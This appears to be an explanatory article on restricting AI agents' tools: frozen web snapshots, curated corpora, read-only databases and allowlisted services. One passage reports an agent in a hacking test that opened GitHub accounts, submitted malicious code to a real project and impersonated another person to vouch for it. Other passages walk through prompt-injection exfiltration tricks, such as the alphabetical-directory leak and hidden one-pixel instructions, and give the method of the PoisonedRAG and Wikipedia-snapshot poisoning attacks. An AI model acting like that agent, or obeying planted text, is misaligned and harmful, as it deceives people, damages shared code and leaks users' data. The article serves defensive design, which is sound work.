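# Intermediate trust tiers for AI agent tools: frozen snapshots, curated corpora, read-only databases and allowlisted services

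## Checkable tools, open tools and the range between them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can call other software. Each piece of software it can call is a tool, such as a calculator, a search engine, a company database or an email account. The model only produces text. When that text matches a command the surrounding program recognises, the program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

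The set of commands can be very small. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could act outside its own text only through commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back and stop. The program ignored anything else the model wrote, but still counted it toward the step limit.

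Tools differ a good deal in what they let in and what they let out. A checkable tool, such as a calculator or a proof checker, gives a result that anyone can verify independently of its source. An open tool, such as an unrestricted browser, returns content that anyone may have written, or can send data or act anywhere. Between them lies an intermediate tier of designs that restrict some of the dangers of an open tool without making its results checkable. Four such designs are in common use:

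- a frozen snapshot, which is a stored copy of web pages, fixed at a date, that the agent searches instead of the live web;
- a curated corpus, which is a document collection that admits only items which pass a stated test of source or content;
- a read-only database, which answers queries and refuses changes;
- an allowlisted service, which is one entry on a list of the only sites, services or operations the agent may reach.

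### Tools as amplification

Amplification means making an agent more capable by giving it more time, copies, helpers or tools, often so that its output can train or oversee another system. The idea comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose essay *Capability amplification* (2016) starts with a system A that answers questions. It builds a better system, A⁺, by calling on A as often as the time limit allows, along with "any other tools at our disposal". In his example, A cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves more readily in water, but it can answer how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar). A person can combine those answers to conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. More elaborate versions in the essay give the agents a large external memory and let them run programs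 on it.

An agent with a browser fits this description. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception, every version of WebGPT gave a higher share of true answers than any version of plain GPT-3. Some of that gain may come from training on human preferences rather than the browser.

Christiano also wanted to use amplification for training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. The combined solutions to easier subproblems provide the training signal for the hard problem. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, describes a loop in which a human works with many copies of a trained assistant to make better decisions than the assistant could alone. Developers then train a new, faster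 assistant to reproduce the group's work, give the human copies of it, and repeat.

A fault that enters in one round can pass into the next. The scheme therefore needs every amplification step to preserve alignment, meaning that if the starting agent does what its overseer wants, the larger system built from it must do so too. This is expected to hold because each copy goes on acting as a human assistant would. But the summary adds that parts of the system which nobody trains, "such as search or logic", must preserve alignment as well. "Search" there probably means a procedure for exploring options, not a web search, but the same reasoning covers any outside tool. Suppose the person in the salt example looks up sugar on a web page instead of asking A. The answer now depends on whoever wrote the page, so the amplified system can go wrong even if A is as trustworthy as before.

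*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. Someone choosing tools doesn't have to settle that dispute. They can ask more narrowly who gains a new way to influence the agent through the tool, and what the agent can do with it that it couldn't do before.

### A proof checker and a live browser

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Once a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether it came from a stranger or an unreliable model, and anyone who doubts the result can run the proof through a second checker. The checker may still have a bug, or the formal statement may fail to express the question somebody wanted answered. But the checker reports only whether the proof passed and perhaps where it failed, so an outsider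 has very little room to put text of their own choosing in front of the agent.

When an agent uses a live browser, anyone who can publish a web page can write what it reads. Each request goes to a computer that somebody else controls, and the address requested can contain data. Forms and buttons let the agent post, buy or delete. A page can also change before someone checks what the agent found there.

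### Prompt injection, exfiltration and poisoning

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named it after an older attack on databases. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read its owner's email. An attacker emails the assistant, claiming that the owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The attack can work because the model receives its owner's request and the attacker's email as one run of text and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

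Exfiltration is the passing of private data to someone not entitled to it, and an agent can do this by reading a web page as well as by sending an email. Anthropic had built the page-fetching tool of its Claude chatbot to open only addresses that the user had typed or that the search tool had returned, so an attacker could not have Claude add private data to the end of an address and visit it. In July 2026 Willison described Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul set up a site with a message asking AI assistants to identify their user by clicking through an alphabetical directory, one letter per link. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

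Poisoning means placing false or hostile documents in a collection so that an agent will retrieve them. Willison reports that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated a case against Google's programming tool Antigravity. A web page posing as a guide to connecting two products contained hidden instructions in one-pixel type. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the programmer's files, and sent them out by opening a malicious site. This page delivered a prompt injection, but poisoning can also work without instructions, as when an agent accepts a wrong drug dose on a page as true.

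### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, anyone who can get it to read their text could steal the data. A single tool can provide the whole combination, and Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents. It could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

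Removing any one part blocks the theft. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. If the agent reads only material that an attacker cannot write, the attacker cannot give it orders. If the agent cannot send data out, it may still obey the attacker's orders and gather the data, but the data never reach the attacker.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers an agent's ability to send data out by far the easiest part to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it limits outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than another model's judgement.

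The alternative is to leave all three parts in place and train the model to ignore injected instructions. This has worked better in 2026 than many expected. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its recent models in Claude Code, a programming agent, with the product's automatic safety filter switched on. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his email assistant, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison accepts that such attacks have become much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful one could do irreversible damage, because past failures don't guarantee that a cleverer attempt will fail. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code that he claims works 80% of the time. The agent unpacks an archive and then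 runs code that accidentally loads a hostile file from it, so the attack doesn't depend on the model obeying a planted instruction.

Fixed rules fail too, as Paul's alphabetical directory shows. Anthropic could fix that failure by removing one permission, but nobody can list every phrasing that might mislead a model. That seems a good reason to restrict tools even for a model that resists injection well.

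The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still give a wrong answer because of a hostile page, or delete files it has permission to delete.

### Reading can have effects

WebGPT was an early case in which developers had to consider how a tool for reading might affect the world. The model had live web access during both training and use. Nakano and colleagues worried that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. If it happened to do this during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, training would probably strengthen the behavior even if no human had ever demonstrated it.

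Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk of giving the model web access to be very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get round those limits. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following existing links "can have side-effects". Opening a link sends a request to a server. Under web standards, this request should not change anything important, but on some sites opening the wrong link logs a user out or deletes a file. Nakano and colleagues concluded that more capable models should require stronger evidence that web access is safe, including during training.

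An incident in July 2026 closely resembled the Wikipedia example. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was running agents on two hacking exercises with open internet access. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, according to Willison's account of the institute's report, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and submitted malicious code to a real project. It then created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the code. The institute had granted internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary products. But it is good evidence that an open tool can be dangerous even when nobody has attacked the agent and no private data is at stake.

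### Four questions to ask of a tool

Checking for the trifecta would not have caught that incident, because the trifecta doesn't include what an agent is allowed to change. A tool profile is a fuller description of a tool, made up of the answers to four questions.

1. Who can write what the tool returns?
2. Can a call carry data out?
3. Can a call change anything?
4. Can anyone check the result?

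An agent's exposure to injection and poisoning depends on who can write to the collections it reads. Identifying these people often takes some tracing, because they include everyone whose text the regular contributors paste in. This applies even to a company's own document store, which looks like trusted material. Håkon Måløy showed in 2026 that hidden instructions in one Word document could cause Microsoft's Copilot assistant to copy them into the next document it helped to draft. That new document, written by a colleague in good faith, then spread the attack further.

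The question about data leaving covers every part of a call, including the search terms, the address and even the order of the requests. A search service run by another company receives each query, whether or not the agent opens a page. The question about change covers deliberate actions, such as posting a comment, and accidental ones, such as opening a link that cancels a subscription.

People use the word "checkable" in two senses. In the first, someone can show that the result is correct, as with a sum or a formal proof. In the second, someone can only replay the call and see what the agent saw. Suppose an agent searches a frozen snapshot and reports that a bridge opened in 1932. If a reviewer repeats the search and finds "1932" on the stored page, the reviewer knows that the agent did not misread or invent the date. But if the page is wrong, the replay will produce the same wrong date,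 so a frozen snapshot is not checkable in the first sense. Replay is still valuable for finding out why an agent failed, because it lets an investigator identify the document that the error came from.

WebGPT's references raised a similar difficulty. The system recorded the title, site and quoted passage for each source, and Nakano and colleagues found that human judges could assess whether sources supported a claim much more easily than whether the claim was true. They also warned that this gives a model an incentive to pick sources that judges will find convincing. A careful judge who reads every quotation may therefore still approve a false answer.

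The table applies the four questions to six tools, assuming a sensible setup for each. In that setup, the calculator, snapshot and corpus run on the operator's own machines, and the database itself blocks changes.

| Tool | Who can write what it returns? | Can a call carry data out? | Can a call change anything? | Can anyone check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Nobody; the input and the program fix the output | No | No | Yes, by working it out again |
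| Frozen snapshot | Anyone with a page on the web before the cut-off date | No | No | Replay only, and exact if the search software stays fixed too |
| Curated corpus | Authors who pass the admission test, and anyone who slips past it | No | No | Replay only, if the operator keeps old versions |
| Read-only database | Anyone whose words end up in a record, including customers who fill in a form | No | No | Replay only, if the operator keeps the data as they stood |
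| Allowlisted service | The service's owner, and its users if it publishes their content | Yes, to that service, and further if the service passes data on | Whatever the permitted operations allow | Usually replay at most, from a saved copy of the response |
| Live browser | Anyone | Yes, to any site | Yes | No; the page may have changed |

The calculator does best on every question, and the live browser does worst or ties for worst. The four tools between them cannot be ranked in a single order. For example, a frozen snapshot contains text by millions of unknown authors, some of them hostile, but queries to it stay local. An allowlisted weather service run by a national forecasting office returns text from one known author, but every query goes to an outside server. The weather service is the better choice for someone worried about injection, and the snapshot is better for someone worried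 about leaks.

The database is hard to rank for a similar reason. If only staff can write to it, its records have fewer possible authors than a snapshot's contents do. But the records change daily, so a reviewer who repeats a query a week later may get a different answer unless the operator kept the old data. Any customer can write to a table of customer complaints, which makes it riskier than a staff-only database running identical software.

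Of these tools, the snapshot and the corpus come closest to having a clear ranking. If its admission test works, a curated corpus whose operator stores every version does at least as well as a snapshot on all four questions. But it has lower coverage, meaning that it holds the needed evidence for a smaller share of the questions an agent is asked, and none of the four questions measures this. A builder who sorts tools into trust levels, whether two or five, has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

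A profile also describes only one tool at a time. It leaves out private data, the first part of the trifecta, because that depends on everything the agent can reach. A read-only database of customer records sends nothing out, but an agent that can use both the database and a live browser has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, though the database's restrictions haven't changed. Some designs therefore attach an information-flow label to each piece of data, recording how far its source is trusted and who may see it, and apply that label to everything the agent derives from the data.

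## Building and using a frozen copy of the web

Researchers have built several frozen snapshots of the web for testing agents, because a comparison is hardly fair if the web changes between runs. Snapshots also suit deployed agents that shouldn't contact other people's servers.

### Choosing the pages and the date

A builder first decides which pages to keep and when to stop collecting, though often someone else has already done the crawling. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), a free test environment for agents that write research reports, offers two public collections. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million pages from 2022. Its compilers left out spam and favoured pages that a commercial search engine scored as likely to be useful, so it holds a lot of Wikipedia, large news outlets and other heavily visited sites. The other is a noisier crawl from December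 2024 with more than 180 million documents, part of a larger set called FineWeb. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025), another test environment, uses 10,960,555 documents from MS MARCO V2.1, a set of pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing with duplicates removed.

A snapshot's date limits what an agent can find. An agent searching ClueWeb22, for example, will find nothing about events in 2023. The date is also approximate, because crawling takes time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that English Wikipedia takes nearly a day to copy and that the image collection COYO-700M took almost a year to gather. A builder should therefore record when the crawler captured each page, rather than put one date on the whole collection.

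After the crawler downloads the pages, a cleaning program strips out menus, advertisements and code. Without code, a page cannot run anything when the agent opens it. But cleaning leaves written instructions in place, including any in one-pixel type like those on the page used to attack Antigravity.

### Hashes and two ways to poison a snapshot

The builder next computes a hash of each page, a short code calculated from the page's content. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody knows how to write another page with the same code. Anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation and check whether the codes match.

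Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 what hashes can and cannot prevent. They studied AI training datasets, but an agent's snapshot has the same weaknesses.

Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between listing a page and downloading it. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many dataset publishers release only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put up different content. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a collection to age, because on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

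The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of the ten collections they studied and counted the visits. The domains returned only a "not found" error, but over six months the researchers recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was captured. Wikipedia produced its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article captured five hours into one snapshot would probably be captured about five hours into the next. Wikipedia published the starting times, so an attacker could predict most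 captures to within about 30 minutes.

The attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot captures it, so that no editor has time to revert the change. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep any real attacker well below these percentages. But someone who wants to mislead an agent about one company or drug needs to change only one article, and can try again at the next snapshot.

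Checking a page's hash protects against split-view poisoning. The publisher computes the hash when first listing the page, so if a new domain owner later changes the content, the hash won't match and the downloading program can discard the page. The check doesn't protect against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already on the page when the publisher computes the hash, so later copies of the poisoned page will match.

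| What happens | Does a hash reveal it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A page changes between listing and download | Yes | Storing the page as well as its address |
| Someone edits a page just before a scheduled capture | No | Capturing in random order, or waiting before release |
| A page was hostile long before the capture | No | Vetting the documents |
| Someone alters the stored copy | Yes, if that person cannot also alter the list of hashes | Limiting who can write to the store |

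Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good material. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a collection of 3.3 million images again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Many of the others had presumably just been resized or saved again, but a strict check would reject them all. A builder who stores the pages avoids this loss, because a stored page should not change and a failed check therefore points to a real problem. This is a strong reason to keep full copies wherever the law and the budget allow.

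The same researchers proposed two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots to counter frontrunning. If Wikipedia captured its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a malicious edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker didn't use other accounts to restore the edit. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors would have reverted about 90% of the vandalism by then. Neither measure would stop someone who makes small, plausible changes to a rarely visited article over several months.

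### The index and the tools

An index makes the collection searchable. In DeepResearchGym, a language model converts each document into 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search software converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers match most closely. Comparing the query with all 87 million documents would take too long, so the software uses an approximate search that finds 90% to 95% of the ten documents a full comparison would rank highest, depending on its settings. The service answers in under half a second. Xu and colleagues also built this kind of index. They added an older kind, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, to test whether results depended on the search method.

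Finally, the builder gives the agent its tools. Both test environments offer only two: search, which returns a ranked list of documents, and fetch, which returns the stored text for a given web address. OpenAI's web search tool for developers has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. The find action would also be useful in a frozen copy, because a long document can take up much of what a model can read at once.

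None of these actions needs a form, a button or an outside connection. Opening an address in a snapshot is only a lookup. If the address isn't stored, the tool should return an error rather than fetch the page from the live web, because fetching it would give the agent access to the live web again. This will come up because agents sometimes request addresses that don't exist. Xu and colleagues check for invalid addresses when they score how well an agent uses its tools.

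### What freezing prevents and what it leaves

If the pages and the index are on the operator's own machines, no search or page request reaches an outside site. Ayush Paul's alphabetical directory would have collected nothing from such an agent, because the agent's clicks would only have looked up stored pages. The agent also couldn't use this tool to edit Wikipedia or open a GitHub account. Nobody outside can change a page after its capture, so an attacker cannot wait for the crawler to store a harmless page and then add malicious instructions to it.

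These benefits depend on where the index runs. Ning and colleagues offer DeepResearchGym as a hosted service, so every query goes to their server. They don't log queries unless the user agrees, and they publish the code for running the whole system locally.

An investigator can also replay a run, but this requires the index, the search settings, the model that converts queries into numbers and a log of the agent's calls, as well as the stored pages. The recorded searches will then return the same documents in the same order. Commercial search services change too often for this kind of replay, which is one reason Ning and colleagues built their own. If the agent itself runs again, however, it may behave differently and not repeat the original mistake, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

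Stored pages also help ordinary readers of an agent's report. The report cites the original web addresses, but those pages may have changed or disappeared by the time someone visits them. The fetch tool in DeepResearchGym returns the archived text, so a reader can see what the agent was given.

Freezing a collection does not remove hostile text that is already in it. Instructions that someone planted in 2022 can still work on an agent that reads them today, even if the original site has since deleted them. As with a live page, how much harm they do depends on the agent's other tools. Unlike someone using the live web, the operator can delete a bad page from the store after finding it, and no outsider can put it back.

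### Snapshot, cached index or approved fetches

A frozen snapshot differs from a cached index, which is a copy of the web that a provider keeps refreshing and serves without contacting the original sites. OpenAI runs a cached index for ChatGPT and describes it in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. The company does not promise when it will refresh a given page, warns that results may not include the time of capture, and tells customers not to use the service as proof of what a page contained at a particular moment. Some pages are missing because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or depends heavily on scripts.

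An agent using a cached index still sends no request to the sites whose pages it reads, which removes the most direct way for an attacker to receive data. But the operator no longer controls the date of the copy. An attacker can change a page after OpenAI has indexed it, and the new version may enter the index at the next refresh. A reviewer who repeats a search the following week may get different results.

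A provider can also offer live search but approve each page before the agent can open it. The search results are then current, which helps when someone needs recent news, but this brings back some of the dangers of live access.

| | Fixed snapshot on the operator's machines | Cached index | Live search with approved fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does a query go? | Nowhere outside | To the provider | To the provider, and perhaps on to a search company |
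| Does opening a page contact the site? | No | No | It may, if the provider approves the page |
| Can pages change during use? | No | Yes, when the provider refreshes them | Yes, at any time |
| Can someone replay a run? | Yes, if the index and software stay fixed | Only from saved results | Only from saved results |

### The four search modes in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, lets its user choose between four modes of web search. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives them as follows:

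- disabled, which turns web search off;
- cached, the default, which returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains;
- indexed, which "gates external web access through the search index";
- live, which fetches the most recent data from the web.

Vaughan (2026) writes in *Indexed Web Search*, part of an independent guide to Codex, that indexed mode arrived in version 0.142.0 on 22 June 2026. According to Vaughan, the mode sends search queries to the live web but lets the agent open only pages approved by OpenAI's server. Users cannot add pages to the approved list.

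If Vaughan is right, indexed mode protects less well than cached mode. He points out that the short extracts in search results can themselves contain injected instructions. If the agent fetches approved pages from the original site, an attacker who got a whole directory of pages approved might also be able to leak data by repeating Paul's trick of spelling out a name through a series of visits.

Vaughan rates the injection risk in cached mode as minimal, arguing that OpenAI has already screened the content. OpenAI claims less in *Config basics*, where it tells users that cached results reduce their exposure to injection from arbitrary live pages, but that they should still treat the results as untrusted. OpenAI's view seems safer, since indexing a page doesn't remove instructions written on it.

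Default settings can give users live search without their choosing it. Codex normally starts in cached mode, but it starts in live mode if the user gives it full access to the computer, unless they set the search mode themselves. For developers who build on OpenAI's models, the company's web search tool is live unless they turn external access off, and an older preview version stays live even then. Live search is also the default in OpenAI's Agents API, a separate service for building agents.

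The search mode also governs only the search tool. Codex can run commands on the user's computer, and a separate setting controls whether those commands can reach the internet. In the restricted mode that lets Codex edit project files, this access is off by default. If someone turns it on, the agent may be able to download a live page with an ordinary command, even while web search is in cached mode.

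### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode combines the cached index with a wider set of restrictions on ChatGPT to block the last step of a data theft, when the data are sent out. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June the company began extending the mode to personal accounts and to businesses that sign up online.

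With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also turns off:

- deep research, which produces long reports from many sources;
- agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites;
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor;
- downloads of files for analysis.

ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web. On personal accounts, the mode stops ChatGPT from accessing connected services live or making changes to them where this conflicts with the mode's protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which connected apps remain available.

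OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's gaps. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer. Data may still escape through an app that an administrator has left on, an unforeseen combination of features, or a new technique. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

### Forecasting tests and leaks from the future

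Researchers also use frozen copies to test forecasting. In a method called pastcasting, an agent forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that testers can then score the forecasts immediately instead of waiting for the events. A frozen copy keeps the agent from looking up the answers, as it could on the live web.

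FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, runs a test of this kind called Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3). It has 2,386 questions, each asked as of a date in late April or May 2026 and settled over the following months. For the 2,015 yes-or-no questions, the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, so lower is better. If an agent gives an event a 70% chance and the event happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score for that question is 0.09.

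Even when the web pages are frozen, a model can have information from after the freeze date. In BTF-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 over all questions and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132. But Opus 5's training data run to May 2026 and Opus 4.8's only to January, so Opus 5 might have learned some of the outcomes in training.

FutureSearch checked whether Opus 5 was remembering answers. It gave the model multiple-choice questions about five events in May, such as the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and the model got all five wrong. The model's lead over other models was smaller on questions settled within days of late May than on those settled six weeks later, the opposite of what remembering would produce. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. In its largest wins, every important source it cited predated the question.

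Five events are a small sample, and FutureSearch has some stake in the result because its own top-ranked entry combines forecasts from several runs that include Opus 5. Still, the checks agree, and together they make it unlikely that remembered outcomes explain much of the lead. FutureSearch acknowledges that a model that knows the news of spring 2026 better may still have an advantage in choosing search terms, even if it knows none of the outcomes.

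The stored pages can leak later information as well. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article in April and adds an election result in June. A crawler that captures the page in July will store the result under an April dateline. Filtering by publication date would let this page through, so a builder needs to filter by the date of capture.

A search engine can leak information even when all the pages are old enough. FutureSearch uses a system called RetroSearch, designed to resemble Google, for its Deep Research Bench and an earlier forecasting test. For each query, RetroSearch runs a live search, removes every result for which it has no stored page, and writes new extracts from the stored text so that the agent can't read today's news in the search results. But the live search still affects which old pages the agent sees. If a company has since gone bankrupt, a search for its name today may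 favour an old article about its debts that few people noticed at the time.

The live search also sends every query to an outside company, although the agent reads only stored pages. The same query may find different pages a month later, so a replay won't be exact unless FutureSearch also keeps the search results. An index built only from the stored pages, like the one in DeepResearchGym, avoids these problems, but it behaves less like the search engine an agent would use in ordinary work.

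## Selecting and vetting a document collection

Freezing a collection keeps out anything written after a set date, while curating it restricts who wrote the documents or what they say. A builder can do either without the other. A hospital that adds each new guideline from a few medical societies has a curated corpus that keeps changing, while a copy of the whole web from last March is frozen but not curated. If the hospital also freezes its collection for six months, it gets both protections, but its guidance may be up to six months out of date.

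### Deciding what to admit

Vetting documents by source takes the least work. The builder chooses some publishers and admits whatever they publish. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) did this for medical questions in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, restricting a search tool to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for health professionals, indexes only peer-reviewed biomedical literature. An attacker then has to get a document past the publisher's editors, which is much harder than putting up a web page. But vetting by source also admits the publisher's errors, and it can admit text written by strangers if the site carries reader comments.

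An automatic quality filter scores each document and rejects those below a threshold. It suits collections too big for anyone to read and removes a lot of spam and garbled text, but it is much worse at catching well-written false text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text's wording. GPT-4 had written most of the false texts, so they read smoothly, and a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all of them also rejected a large share of the legitimate ones.

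A human reviewer can judge whether a document is correct, current and suitable for the agent's work. The reviewer should read the cleaned text that the agent will receive, because the formatted page may hide instructions in tiny type. This test takes by far the most work, so a builder will usually want to narrow the collection by source and filter out broken files first.

### Provenance and permission to add documents

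Once a document is in, the operator needs to know how it got there. A useful record for each document includes:

- the publisher, the original address and the date of capture;
- the hash of the stored text;
- the person or rule that admitted it, and the person who proposed it;
- the version, with any correction or retraction the publisher has announced.

The hash shows only that the document has not changed since it was admitted. If an account is compromised, the names let the operator find and remove everything that came in through it.

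An admission test protects a collection only against documents that arrive by the routes it covers. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker can get text into a collection by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or running a website that the builder later copies. The Wikipedia route is the frontrunning that Carlini and colleagues described. Zou and colleagues also list insiders, who can add text to a company's private documents. In a company, the simplest precaution is to hold new documents in a queue until somebody other than the contributor approves them. The agent's own output should go through the same queue, because one bad document can otherwise lead the agent to write more, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot.

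### Removing errors and retracted work

Publishers often correct a document without changing the original. The European Union, for example, publishes corrections to its laws as separate notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked for these corrections in EurlexResources, a public collection of EU legal texts. Of 2,082 testable corrections, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing and the error was still there. The French text of one directive requires employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. Everything in the collection came from an official source, so vetting by source alone would have admitted all of it.

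Science has the same problem. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer supports the findings, because of honest error, fraud or another fault. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scholarly texts, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying for his study, he co-founded a company that sells related tools, and he had to change his rule for finding the legal errors after it failed its first check. But he has published the data, and the gaps are so large that moderate errors in the counts would hardly affect the conclusion.

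A builder can't rely on the model to screen out retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 prominent retracted articles, and they wrongly described the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a test with 93 questions about stem-cell research, ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles. The questions were drawn from retracted articles, so that share is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the test shows that the model would rely on retracted work when it found it.

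The operator can instead compare the collection with public lists of retractions and corrections. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, distributes the Retraction Watch database, and the EU's legal website links each law to its corrections. The operator has to repeat the comparison on a schedule, because a journal may retract a paper years after it was added to the collection. When a document matches an entry, the operator can delete it, replace it with the corrected version or keep it with a label.

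Labeling documents as original or corrected works well in helping models choose the right version. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%. The labels made the question easy, but a search tool can supply the same labels whenever it returns a document. Deleting a retracted paper is safer than labeling it, unless users need to ask about the paper itself.

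### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

Corrections deal with honest mistakes, but an attacker who plants documents on purpose can do a lot of damage with very few, as Zou and colleagues showed in 2024. Their attack, PoisonedRAG, targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection and gives the best matches to a language model to answer from.

The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The planted text has to rank among the top search results for that question and then persuade the model that the answer is true. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each task. To persuade the model, they had GPT-4 write a short passage reporting that Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. They then put the question in front of the passage, which made the text resemble the question closely enough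 for the search software to rank it highly.

The attacker in this version cannot read the collection, query the model or examine the search software, but can add five texts for each question. The researchers tested this attack on 100 questions from each of three standard sets. The software retrieved five texts at a time for Google's model PaLM 2. They then repeated the test with all three question sets on a full copy of English Wikipedia.

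| Collection | Number of honest texts | Share of questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages from Bing) | 8,841,823 | 91% |
| English Wikipedia, December 2018 | 21,015,324 | 94% to 100% |

The size of the collection gave almost no protection, because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question. In the smallest collection, the five texts planted for a question made up about one in every 536,000 texts, but they made up nearly all of the search results.

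Several simple defences gave little protection. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, since GPT-4 had worded each text differently. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five brought in many more legitimate texts, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The attack was less effective against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates between 52% and 72%.

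### Attacks and defences since 2024

Later defences compare the retrieved texts with one another. Five texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another more than legitimate texts do, so a program can look for a tight cluster and remove it. TrustRAG (2025) does this and also asks the model to assess the retrieved texts. In tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, reported in *Divide and Doubt* (2026), TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to about 2%.

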